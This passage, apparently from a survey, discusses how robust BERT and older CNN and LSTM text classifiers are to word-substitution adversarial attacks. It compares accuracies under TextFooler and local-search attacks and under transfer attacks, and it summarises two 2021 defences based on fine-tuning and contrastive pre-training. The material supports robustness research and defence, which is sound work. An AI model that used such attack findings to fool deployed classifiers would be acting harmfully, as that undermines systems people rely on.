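Even the advantage on classification may depend on how hard the attacker tries. Lu and colleagues attacked ordinary models with TextFooler and with a local search that looks for the worst change at every step, which takes more queries. These are the accuracies under each attack:

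| Dataset and attack | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFooler | 5.8% | 8.2% | 36.2% |
| IMDB, local search | 2.0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 54.5% | 59.2% | 70.1% |
| AG News, local search | 52.1% | 55.3% | 50.2% |

Under the more thorough search, BERT's large lead on IMDB nearly disappeared, and BERT fell from first place to last on AG News. BERT's adversarial examples may be harder to find than those of the older networks, but not much rarer.

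Neither comparison isolates pre-training, because BERT also differs from the older networks in size, architecture and tokenization. Jin and colleagues' CNN and LSTM were also partly pre-trained, since they started from GloVe embeddings. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that pre-trained embeddings alone contribute little. Examples made for other models fooled word-based models 41.5% of the time on average when the embeddings started from random values, 38.4% when they came from GloVe and 41.3% when they came from word2vec. Such examples fooled the BERT family, which is pre-trained throughout, 21.0% of the time. Within that family, models with more pre-training data were also harder to fool with examples made for models with less. These figures are all for examples made for another model, and an attacker who can query the target directly does much better.

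Two training methods from 2021 deal with the two stages separately. *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) changes fine-tuning. It minimizes the sum of two terms, one for the task and one that encourages the model to retain information from its pre-trained version:

$$\min\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}}$$

A larger $\alpha$ ties the fine-tuned model more closely to the pre-trained one.

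*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) instead trains BERT on altered texts without labels before fine-tuning. This made the fine-tuned model more robust to word substitution, and combining it with adversarial training worked better than adversarial training alone. Some of the weakness is therefore already present after BERT's standard pre-training.
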